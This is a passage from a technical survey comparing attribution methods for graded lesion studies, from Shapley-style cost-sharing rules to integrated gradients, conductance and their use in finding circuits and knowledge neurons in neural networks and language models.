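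*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) reaches the same limit by a different method. It first isolates the part of a change that is due to interactions between inputs, then divides each interaction according to the geometry of the transition, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally. In the running example, neither component produces anything alone, so the entire output is an interaction and the methods differ only in how they split it.

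Moulin and Vohra also characterise the methods that remain when the null-player axiom is dropped. These methods may charge a step to someone other than the participant who took it. Postal services do this when they charge the same for rural and urban letters although the costs differ, on the principle that people with equal demands should pay the same. But they charge more for international letters, on the principle that nobody should pay for costs that others cause. Moulin and Vohra note that the two principles are incompatible. The null-player axiom is hard to give up in a lesion study, because a method that gives credit to a component that has no effect does not measure contributions.

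### What the axioms meant in cost sharing

Cost-sharing theorists have concentrated on three members of this family. We can compare them by measuring each component in the units it supplies. Component 1 then goes from 0 to 6, component 2 goes from 0 to 2, and the output is the amount by which their sum exceeds 7.

| Rule | Path from (0, 0) to (6, 2) | Share of component 1 | Share of component 2 |
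| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | Average over the one-at-a-time orders | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Aumann–Shapley | Straight line | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Serial cost sharing | Equal amounts up to (2, 2), then component 1 alone | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The Shapley–Shubik method is the ordinary Shapley value, applied to demands that each go from zero to their full amount in one step. Serial cost sharing raises all demands by equal amounts, and each participant drops out when its own demand is met, so a participant with a small demand never pays for costs that arise only because others demanded more. In the example, component 2 is used up when the total reaches 4, long before any output appears.

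The serial rule requires the components to be measured in a common unit. On the scale of participation levels, every component ends at 1, so they all finish together and the serial path is the diagonal. Two inputs to the same artificial neuron have a common unit, but two brain regions usually don't.

The Aumann–Shapley rule rests on the principle that if the cost depends only on the total quantity, every unit should cost the same, no matter who ordered it. In the example, 8 units produce an output of 1, so each unit gets 1/8 and the components get 6/8 and 2/8. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) observe in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that this axiom is desirable in economics but often has no meaning for formal systems. Whether it has a meaning for lesions depends on the system. In a neuron that adds up its inputs, a unit of signal from component 1 has the same effect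 as a unit from component 2, but a region for memory and a region for movement don't obviously supply units of the same good.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models*, list six basic axioms, including efficiency, symmetry and invariance to changes of unit. For cost problems, adding the price principle to these axioms singles out Aumann–Shapley. Adding monotonicity instead, which requires that a participant who demands more never pays less, singles out Shapley–Shubik.

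Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, a participant's share of the cost can fall when its demand rises. Suppose two participants demand x1 and x2 units, the cost is x1·x2/(x1 + x2), and participant 2 demands 1 unit. If participant 1 raises its demand from 1 to 3, the cost rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but participant 1's Aumann–Shapley share falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Its Shapley–Shubik share rises from 0.25 to about 0.38. In a lesion study, strengthening a component could likewise improve the outcome but lower that component's share.

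An advantage of the straight line is that the shares don't depend on how finely the experimenter divides the system. Baier and colleagues point out that when several parameters move together along the line, their Aumann–Shapley shares add up to the share of a single parameter that replaces them. Suppose an experimenter splits component 1 into two halves that supply 3 units each. The straight line gives each half 0.375, so component 1 still has 0.75 in total. Shapley–Shubik now gives a third to each of three indispensable components, so component 1's total rises from one half to two thirds. The borders between brain regions or groups of neurons are often a matter of convention, so this seems a better argument for the straight line in lesion studies than the uniform price.

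Friedman adds a result on consistency, roughly the requirement that when one participant pays its share and leaves, the rule still assigns the others the same shares. All three rules satisfy it. Aumann–Shapley and serial cost sharing are the only consistent additive extensions of their own two-person versions. The two-person version of Shapley–Shubik has other consistent additive extensions, but none of them both ignores the participants' identities and is independent of units.

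### A line is straight only on a given scale

Component 2 might be a round patch of tissue that contributes in proportion to its intact area, while the experimenter records the diameter of what is left. At half the diameter, a quarter of the area remains. If component 1's level and component 2's diameter rise together at the same rate, the path is a straight line on the experimenter's chart, but in terms of contributions it is s1 = t and s2 = t². Component 1 receives 0.61 when the path is straight on this chart and 0.75 when it is straight on a chart of areas, although the system is the same.

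The shares depend on how one component's scale curves relative to another's. If the experimenter records both components by diameter, both levels follow t², the path still runs along the diagonal, and the shares stay at 0.75 and 0.25. Changing the unit or the zero point also has no effect, so straight paths remain straight on the dose axis of Ahmad and colleagues, which runs from −1 to +1. Ward and colleagues point out that even nonlinear changes of scale leave the Shapley value unchanged, because it uses only the two ends of each component's range.

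If the function has a kink on the diagonal, even a very slight bend in the path can change the shares substantially. When the scarcer of two inputs determines the output, F = min(s1, s2), averaging over small displacements gave each component 0.5. If component 2 follows t^1.01 instead of t, it is the scarcer input at every moment and receives the whole output. In a related result, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if a neural network contains maxima or thresholds, there may be no limit to how much the straight-line shares change per unit of change in the input.

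The path does not affect the shares if the outcome is a sum of terms that each depend on one component. Each component's share is then the final value of its term minus the initial value, whichever path is taken. For smooth outcomes, this is the only case in which the path never matters, because wherever components interact, two paths can enclose some of the interaction and give different shares.

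The straight line matches the Shapley average for all multilinear outcomes, but this is a weaker property than path independence. With F = s1·s2, both methods give each component one half. The path s1 = t, s2 = t² instead gives the first component one third and the second two thirds. Restoring one component fully before the other gives all the credit to the one restored last, and the Shapley average is the mean over the two possible orders.

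Ward and colleagues, who work at the company Zest AI, tested how much the path matters for a trained model. They trained a decision-tree classifier on 600 points in two clusters at opposite corners of a square, and divided its predictions between the two coordinates. A tree's output changes in jumps, so for the straight line they used generalized integrated gradients, a method that divides each jump by the Shapley value of the regions that meet there. (In the earlier case where two components must both reach 0.6, this rule would give each of them half.)

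At first both methods gave the coordinates nearly equal shares. The researchers then added training points scattered over the whole square, which changed the classifier's predictions in the two corners without clusters. With 100 extra points, the first coordinate's Shapley share was up to about twice the second's, and with 200 it was up to six times as large. The straight-line shares changed much less.

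Ward and colleagues conclude that the straight line is the safer default, because one-at-a-time paths pass through regions with little training data. But the added points were correct information about those regions, so a method whose results barely change in response to them also fails to capture what the model does there. The same trade-off arises in lesion studies. A network with one component intact and another missing may be in a state that never arises in normal use, and its behaviour there may be arbitrary, but this is also the state in which a backup becomes visible.

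### Paths that a system can follow

One way to choose is to ask how the system could actually change. Baier, Funke and Majumdar take this approach to parametric Markov chains, which are systems that move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on adjustable parameters. Their example is a scheme by Knuth and Yao for imitating a die with coin flips. In the modified version, three coins land heads with probabilities x, y and z, and the chance of rolling a 1 is

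x·y·(1 − z) / (1 − y·z).

With fair coins this is 1/6. If x rises to 3/4, y falls to 1/4 and z stays at 1/2, the chance drops to 3/28, a change of −0.0595. Baier and colleagues calculate the shares for the two standard rules, and the separate orders follow from their intermediate values:

| Path | Share of x | Share of y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change x first | 0.0833 | −0.1429 |
| Change y first | 0.0357 | −0.0952 |
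| Shapley–Shubik average | 0.0595 | −0.1190 |
| Straight line | 0.0583 | −0.1178 |

The standard rules differ by about 2% on x, but the two orders differ by more than a factor of two. An engineer who knows the order in which the coins changed would therefore discard relevant information by using either standard rule. Baier and colleagues recommend paths that reflect "admissible" behaviour. Sometimes it is unrealistic for all the parameters to change at once, as the straight line requires, and sometimes no parameter can make its whole change in one step, as Shapley–Shubik requires. They consider both standard rules sound for preliminary results when nothing is known about the order. Every point on the path must also be a valid setting, with all probabilities between 0 and 1.

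Baier and colleagues' main theorem is that an algorithm can always decide whether a share reaches a given threshold, if the outcome is a ratio of polynomials and the threshold is a rational number. Numerical approximation alone can't always decide this, because the share and the threshold might be equal. Shares can contain logarithms; the straight-line share of x, for example, is exactly 2·ln(7/6) − 1/4. The proof therefore uses Baker's theorem, which limits how close a combination of logarithms can come to zero without being zero. In practice, Baier and colleagues expect ordinary numerical integration to be enough.

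These shares belong to parameters rather than to people or agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which assigns responsibility to the players whose strategies produced the outcome.

Machine learning researchers have made similar proposals. Ward and colleagues suggest following the most probable sequence of transitions between the start and the end. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) includes known causal relations among the inputs in its calculation. On a synthetic benchmark, it matched the true causal effects better than the comparison methods did, using a fraction of the computation that causal Shapley values need. Such methods need a causal graph, which a lesion experiment is often meant to discover.

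### Is the straight line the only method that meets its axioms?

Integrated gradients apply the straight path to the inputs of a neural network, for instance by brightening an image gradually from black. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. To support it, they claimed that only path methods satisfy efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom and implementation invariance (inputs receive the same shares in any two networks that compute the same function). They also claimed that, among single paths, only the straight line always treats symmetric inputs alike. They acknowledged that the Shapley–Shubik average meets the same axioms, but thought it required too much computation.

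Lundstrom and colleagues show that the broader claim doesn't follow from Friedman's theorem, on which it relied, and is false if paths can't turn back, as in Friedman's definition. The theorem is about cost sharing, where costs never fall when demand rises and cost shares are never negative. Neither restriction holds for neural networks, so the four axioms allow paths that turn back.

In the running example, a path can give component 1 a negative share even though strengthening that component never lowers the output. One such path restores component 1 and then component 2, removes them in the same order, and restores them again in the same order. Component 2 gains 1 each time it is restored, and component 1 loses 1 when it is removed, so their shares are 2 and −1. These shares add up to the output and satisfy all four axioms. No mixture of paths along which levels never fall could give component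 1 a negative share here.

To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no share may be negative if the outcome never falls as the components move towards their final values. The broader claim then holds for smooth functions, provided that mixtures of rising paths also count as path methods. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the outcome non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then uses linearity to subtract the added function's contribution. The result extends to networks with kinks if almost every path in the mixture spends zero total time at the kinks. Their paper left open the conjecture that every method satisfying the original four axioms is a mixture of paths if the paths may also move backward.

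The narrower claim fails because other single paths also treat symmetric inputs alike, as Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021. Under serial cost sharing, for example, two inputs with the same baseline and final value always rise together, so they receive equal shares if the function treats them alike. Yet the serial rule gives components 1 and 2 shares of 1 and 0, while the straight line gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

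Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair this claim by requiring that the shares don't depend on the inputs' units or zero points. One can then rescale every input to run from 0 to 1. Since all the inputs then have the same start and end, symmetry implies that a single path must follow the diagonal. The serial rule fails the requirement because its path changes with the units.

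Their other characterisations don't assume a single path. One assumes proportionality, the machine-learning version of the uniform price. Another fixes the shares for products of powers, so that s1²·s2 splits in the ratio 2 to 1, and extends them to other smooth functions through Taylor approximations. The theorems are correct but give no independent reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.5 in the running example, because anyone who doubts that a component with three times the weight deserves three times the credit will also doubt proportionality. Ward and colleagues go further and say that the axioms that make either rule unique are irrelevant to most uses of machine learning.

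### What no path can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any method that is complete (efficient) and linear, a component's positive share doesn't support the inference that weakening the component a little would lower the outcome. Linearity here means only that if the outcome is a sum of one-component terms, each component's share depends on its own term alone. The Shapley value and every path method meet both conditions.

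Three curves for a single component illustrate the problem, with straight lines between the points shown:

| Curve | Level 0 | Level 0.8 | Level 0.9 | Level 1 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady rise | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Overshoot | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dip | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Weakening the component from 1 to 0.9 lowers the outcome on the first curve and raises it on the second, but the component's share is 1 on both. On the third curve, the same lesion halves the outcome, and the share is 0. With only one component, changing the path or taking finer steps does not change these shares.

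Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general theorem about a user who tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the share alone. The user's worst-case chances of recognising each kind add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves. As in the table, the proof keeps the curve fixed near the current value and changes its shape only in the part nearer the baseline, until the share equals any desired number.

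The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside the neighbourhood in question. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to continue any local behaviour with straight pieces, as neural networks of moderate size can. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose shares do show the direction of the effect. It also doesn't cover the complete removal of a component, but the AND and OR gates already showed that removal can have opposite results even when the shares are equal.

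Bilodeau and colleagues also analyze an average case, because a worst case over all possible models may be a poor guide to trained ones. For simple curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the share has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images, training ten networks on each. They changed features by up to 10% of their range and tested how well each method's scores predicted whether a higher value raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value, were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were also no better than guessing on images. Completeness and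 linearity alone therefore can't explain the image results.

Later papers mostly narrow or supplement the result rather than dispute it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the result depends on complicated functions and offers no clear way forward. It proves a separate impossibility for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that giving shares to groups of features avoids the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features. When features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. Averaging over an ensemble of models restores equitable shares but loses completeness within groups of related features.

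Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only complete and linear attribution methods, and they prove that the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result too broadly when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this reading. They list the path and the baseline among five choices that can determine an attribution, and ask researchers to report them.

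As a more direct remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and querying the model until it is answered. For a lesion study, this means weakening the component slightly and measuring the result. Questions about many components at once require more evaluations. In their example with ten features, where the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 evaluations detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

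## Path integrals for units inside a neural network

An experimenter can weaken a unit directly by scaling it, or indirectly by weakening the network's input, for instance by darkening an image. Weakening the input changes every unit that depends on it. A method called conductance gives shares to internal units by tracking them as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. The experimenter chooses only the input's path, and the units' path depends on the network.

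### From the input to the hidden units

Conductance builds on integrated gradients, the straight-path method for a network's inputs from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For an input with features x1, …, xn, such as pixels, and a baseline input x′, feature i receives

IG(i) = (xi − xi′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

This is the Aumann–Shapley value of the features. A feature at participation level s has the value xi′ + s(xi − xi′), so differentiating with respect to s puts the factor xi − xi′ in front of the derivative. This factor also makes a feature's credit depend on the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues note that a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even in a picture of a blackbird.

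The integral is meant to deal with saturation. Let F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The derivative at x = 2 is zero, so a score based on that point alone gives x no credit. Along the path from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change in input gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole output.

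The method also takes little computation. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating derivatives in a network, handles all the features in one pass, so Sundararajan and colleagues need between 20 and 300 passes however many features there are. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, the Shapley value takes 10,000 evaluations for just one ordering of the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues are less sure that the straight path gives better answers. For F = min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x1 is the smaller value all along the line and receives all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

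Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. If the input can affect the output only through a certain layer, the chain rule splits its effect into one term for each unit h1, …, hm of that layer:

∂F/∂xi = Σj ∂F/∂hj × ∂hj/∂xi.

The conductance of unit j collects the terms that pass through it, from all the inputs:

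Cond(j) = Σi (xi − xi′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hj × ∂hj/∂xi dt.

The conductances of the units in each layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), because they are the same terms as before, grouped by hidden unit instead of by input. In a network with ten such layers, the conductances of all the units therefore add up to ten times the change in the output, so conductances divide the outcome among the units within a layer but not among the layers.

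### The network sets the path

Calculated from this formula, conductance is slow, because it requires the effect of every input on every hidden unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that these separate effects are unnecessary. As t increases, input i moves at the constant speed xi − xi′. If we move the sum over inputs inside the integral, it becomes

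Σi ∂hj/∂xi × (xi − xi′) = dhj/dt,

which is the speed at which unit j's own value is changing. Therefore

Cond(j) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hj × dhj/dt dt.

This is the general formula for a path method, with hidden units as the components. The path is the curve that the layer's values trace as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. To calculate a unit's share, one runs the network on a series of inputs along that line. At each step one multiplies the output's derivative with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's value since the last step, then adds up the products over all steps.

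A straight line at the input usually becomes a curve in the hidden layer. Suppose that a single input x goes from 0 to 1, that two hidden units have the values h1 = x and h2 = x², and that the output is h1·h2. The output then rises from 0 to 1, and the conductances are

Cond(1) = ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/3 and Cond(2) = ∫₀¹ x × 2x dx = 2/3.

A straight path in the hidden layer would give each unit 1/2. In the previous section, the experimenter obtained 1/3 and 2/3 by choosing a curved path, raising one component as t and the other as t², whereas here the first layer curves the path. If that layer computed h2 = x⁹, the conductances would be 0.1 and 0.9, even though the units would still go from 0 to 1 and the rest of the network would use them in the same way.

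The network reaches every state on the curve for some input, whereas no value of x puts both units at 0.5, the midpoint of the straight path. The intermediate inputs may still be unusual, such as a half-dark photograph. A more serious limitation for lesion studies is that nobody intervenes on a hidden unit, so a backup can stay inactive along the whole curve and receive no credit, as on the diagonal.

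Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a unit's value may also fall along the path. Let h1 = 4x(1 − x), which rises to 1 and returns to 0, let h2 = x, and let the output again be h1·h2. The output is 0 at both the baseline and x = 1, and the conductances are −2/3 for h1 and 2/3 for h2. Because h1 ends at its baseline value, lesioning it would not change the output, and raising h1 never lowers the output. Its negative share violates non-decreasing positivity, an axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added to repair the uniqueness claims for path methods. They apply integrated gradients to internal neurons, but their axioms concern inputs and baselines. Dhamdhere and colleagues likewise say that they have no uniqueness theorem for conductance, and they defend it as the natural result of the chain rule.

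### Early tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler scores:

- Activation is just the unit's value. In many networks this is never negative, so it can't show whether a unit raises or lowers the output.
- Gradient × activation multiplies the value by the output's derivative at the actual input. If a unit has the value 1.1 and the next one passes on only the excess over 1, the output is 0.1 but the score is 1.1.
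- Internal influence averages the derivative along the path without multiplying by the change in the unit. If a unit goes from 0 to −1 and the output equals its value, the score is +1 although the output fell.

The first network was an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Its units were 5,484 filters, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image. For 100 images, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring filters under each method, removed them one at a time, and correlated the scores with the resulting drop in the output for the predicted label. They repeated the comparison on 100 texts, using a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

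In a separate test, they trained a simple linear classifier on the top filters to tell five labels apart, such as five kinds of boat. They did this for four sets of labels, with about 30 training images and 20 test images per label.

| Score | Correlation with lesions, images | Correlation with lesions, reviews | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
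| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Gradient × activation matches the lesions best, but Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a derivative. If that makes single lesions a poor test of gradient × activation, it also weakens the case for conductance, which is judged by the same test. In the h1·h2 example, a score that matched single lesions perfectly would give each unit 1, but conductance can't do this because its scores must add up to the change in the output.

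The classifier test doesn't depend on lesions, and conductance does best on it. With 20 filters, however, conductance beats gradient × activation by at most about 14 of 400 test images. The test also measures whether a filter predicts a label well, not whether the original network relied on that filter.

Removing several filters at once gave more direct evidence. On average, the network changed its prediction after losing 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance, and only 3 of the 100 images required removing more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. The researchers do not report the same test for gradient × activation, the stronger competing method.

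In the review network, conductance measured across about 4,000 sentences showed that almost all of the 256 filters contributed to either positive or negative judgements, but not both. Three filters had high conductance for the phrase "not good", and other sentences that activated the same route mostly contained negations or words that weaken a statement.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose values differed most from their baseline values, measured on a black image, and set them all to those baselines. They compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. One of the competing methods was DeepLIFT, which passes finite differences back through the network instead of derivatives. It is fast, but because the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, it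 can give different shares in two networks that compute the same function.

| Method | Mean error, layer 1 | Mean error, layer 2 | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Derivative at the input × change in value | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, simple rule throughout | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
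| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

Following the path didn't improve predictions of the lesions' effects here. A single derivative did just as well in a fraction of the time, and using 100 steps instead of 10 didn't help. But the researchers had measured the output before its final squashing function to avoid saturation, the problem that the path is supposed to solve, and they warn that a single derivative may not do as well elsewhere. They also say that better batching would make conductance faster. DeepLIFT's advantage came from a second rule for the later layers, which its developers had added for cases where the simple rule and integrated gradients both fail.

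Lundstrom and colleagues later removed neurons from ResNet-152, a larger image classifier, in order of their average conductance. In an early layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, and removing the lowest-ranked first did less damage than removing neurons at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. The researchers suspect that importance is spread evenly across that layer's neurons, since the network has to distinguish 1,000 categories.

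They also restricted the sum over inputs in the conductance formula to the pixels of one image region. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked neurons by their contribution through the pixels of the right-hand light. Removing the top 1% shifted the input attributions to the left-hand light and slightly raised the network's confidence in its label, from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions over the image. The left-hand light could evidently support the prediction without the neurons ranked highest for the right-hand one, so their large share did not mean that the prediction depended on them.

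### Variants that look alike

Researchers who study language models have adopted related methods that differ in which quantities move. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list three in an appendix: conductance, IG-inputs and IG-activations. They consider conductance "arguably the most principled" of these, but observe that recent benchmarks don't include it. On the h1·h2 example, the methods give the following scores, with IG-activations in two versions:

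| Variant | What moves | Score of h1 | Score of h2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance | The input | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | The input | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, whole layer | Both hidden units, at the same rate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG-activations, one unit | One hidden unit, with the other intact | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The notation can also be confusing. One formula for conductance in the appendix moves the hidden unit in a straight line, which would give 1/2 and 1/2, but the sum directly below it follows the curve, as Shrikumar and colleagues do.

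*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces IG-inputs. Its components are the connections between attention heads and other units, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections. An older method estimates the effect of replacing a connection's signal by multiplying the change in the signal by one derivative, taken in the intact model. This estimate suffers from saturation, and it fails completely if the outcome is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the lesioned model's predictions are from the intact model's. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the intact model, so all the derivatives there are zero too. IG-inputs therefore averages the derivative over five blends of the actual input with a "corrupted" one, such as a sentence with a different name, and multiplies the average by the total change in the signal.

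Conductance multiplies a unit's derivative by the change in its value at each step of the path, whereas IG-inputs averages the derivative over the path and multiplies once by the total change. The two scores differ by the covariance, along the path, between the unit's derivative and the speed at which its value changes. In the example, h1 moves at a constant speed, so both methods give it 1/3. For h2, the derivative is x and the speed is 2x. Both are largest at the end of the path, so averaging them separately gives h2 a score of 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the IG-inputs total falls short of the output by 1/6. With only five steps, IG-inputs gives scores of 0.44 and 0.60, which sum to 1.04, so a coarse calculation can make it appear to satisfy efficiency by accident.

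This may not matter much for finding circuits, since Hanna and colleagues use the scores to decide which connections to keep, not to divide an outcome. They acknowledge that the scores estimate the effects of single lesions poorly.

IG-activations comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The components are features, which are directions in a model's internal state that a separate network has learned to pick out and that people can often interpret. The method aims to estimate the effect of replacing one feature with its value on another input, so the formula changes that feature and leaves the others alone. When only one component is changed, the integral equals the effect of a complete lesion, so both scores in the example are 1.

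But Marks and colleagues save time by calculating the scores in parallel for features that don't depend on each other. Hanna and colleagues describe the procedure as going through the model one sublayer at a time, with a fixed number of runs for each. Each run can hold a layer in only one state, so all its features must change together, and the scores in the example become 1/2 and 1/2. Adding steps brings the scores closer to these straight-path shares, not to the single-lesion effects they are supposed to estimate. The difference disappears only if the features in a layer don't interact. The scores also add up to the effect of replacing that one sublayer's output, which can be smaller than the total change in the outcome because other connections bypass the sublayer.

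In the software that accompanies *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Hanna and colleagues found a further variant. It mixes the current output of every unit in the model with that unit's value on the corrupted input, in the same proportion for all units. This variant comes closest to the Aumann–Shapley value because the components of all layers rise together. Suppose one unit passes its signal to a second, which passes it to the output, so that the output is s1·s2. Along the diagonal, where s1 and s2 rise together from 0 to 1, each unit receives 1/2. Conductance gives each unit the full output because they are in different layers.

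Researchers still use IG-inputs. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applies it to find the connections that make language models overstate their confidence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to locate the parts of a model to edit when a fact changes. Both justify it by saturation, which is a reason to measure at more than one point but not to prefer any one of these paths.

### Knowledge neurons

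The difference between scaling one unit and scaling a layer also affects an earlier and influential method. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank, P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The score of a neuron with the value w is

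w × ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂w (αw) dα,

where α scales the neuron from 0 to its actual value. As written, only one neuron moves, so the integral equals the drop in P when that neuron alone is set to zero. A calculation with 20 steps would then only approximate what one ordinary lesion measures exactly.

The experiments probably scaled all the neurons in a layer together, rather than one at a time as the formula describes. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons each. For a fact with nine prompts, scaling every neuron separately in 20 steps would take about 6.6 million derivative calculations, yet Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds. Scaling a whole layer at once would take 2,160 calculations. If so, the published scores are straight-path shares within each layer, not single-neuron effects.

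The researchers kept only neurons with high scores on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to remove those that respond to grammar or particular words. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. Zeroing or doubling neurons selected for high activation lowered it by only about 1%.

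Dai and colleagues also used the neurons to edit facts. They changed the output weights of about four neurons to replace one answer with another, such as a different city. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and in 34.4% it became the intended one. With randomly chosen neurons, the figures were 4.7% and zero.

These results show that the selected neurons affect the expression of facts, but not that graded scaling was needed to find them. Activation is a weak comparison because it ignores the output, and the study didn't compare its scores with complete lesions or a single derivative. On average, the correct answer keeps about 71% of its probability after the neurons are set to zero, so much of the fact's expression must depend on something else. Dai and colleagues name the interactions between knowledge neurons as a gap in their study.

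A forum summary, also titled *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, described the attribution method as well justified, although the summary's author later called a sceptical response "quite reasonable". *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) still uses a descendant of the method as the standard way to locate facts in neurons, but argues that learned features are better units of analysis.

### A straight path from one layer to the next

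Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post from an AI safety organisation, argues explicitly for moving a whole hidden layer in a straight line. It aims to measure how strongly each unit in one layer affects each unit in the next. It adds an axiom about coordinates to the usual axioms for path methods. A layer's state is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow from the baseline. If we rotate the axes so that one points along the arrow, that axis should get all the credit, because the state has no component along the others.

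Only the straight path always meets this requirement. It stays on the arrow, so the values along the other axes never change and get no credit. For any other path, one can construct a network in which sideways movement gets credit. The requirement therefore excludes conductance. In the example with h1 = 4x(1 − x), the arrow at x = 1 points entirely along h2, but conductance gives h1 a share of −2/3. The proof that no other method qualifies relies on Friedman's theorem, so it needs the same correction as the other uniqueness claims.

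The argument for the new axiom is that hidden layers have no natural axes, so results shouldn't depend on the choice of axes. This is more convincing for some layers than others. Arora and colleagues point out that where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately, the neurons form a special set of axes. Rotating these axes changes what the function does. An experimenter studying individual neurons may then have good reason to follow a path on which their values rise at different rates.

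Apollo Research leaves the choice of baseline open. One option is the average state over many inputs, but one layer's average state generally doesn't produce the next layer's average state. Suppose a unit receives −1 and 1 equally often and passes on only positive values. Its average input is 0, which would produce an output of 0, but its average output is 0.5. Shares measured from the first layer's average would then not add up to the second layer's difference from its own average. Conductance avoids this problem because each layer's baseline is its state on the same baseline input.

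A unit may have a positive share on one input and a negative share on another, and these would cancel in a plain average over inputs. The post therefore takes the root mean square, so the shares no longer satisfy efficiency. Looking at one input at a time doesn't solve the problem because, as a reply in the comments explains, the arrow's own direction then always receives all the credit, and every input would seem to have its own feature.

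One commenter asks whether a path integral is just slower than a lesion. It is for a single pair of units. For all pairs between two layers of 1,000 units, another commenter calculates that lesions would take a million runs, while a path integral with ten steps would take 10,000 runs and backward passes.

Another commenter, who admits to being unsure, rejects efficiency itself and sees no reason to care about derivatives near the baseline. The reply is that without a fixed total, the numbers are hardly attributions. Each position is reasonable for a different question. In the h1·h2 example, effects of 1 and 1 correctly describe what happens when each unit is removed, and they need to add up to the output only if one wants to divide it between the units. The objection about the baseline is harder to answer, because a straight path counts levels near zero as heavily as levels near one, although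 a network in normal use may never come close to the baseline.

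## Controlled graded lesions in small networks

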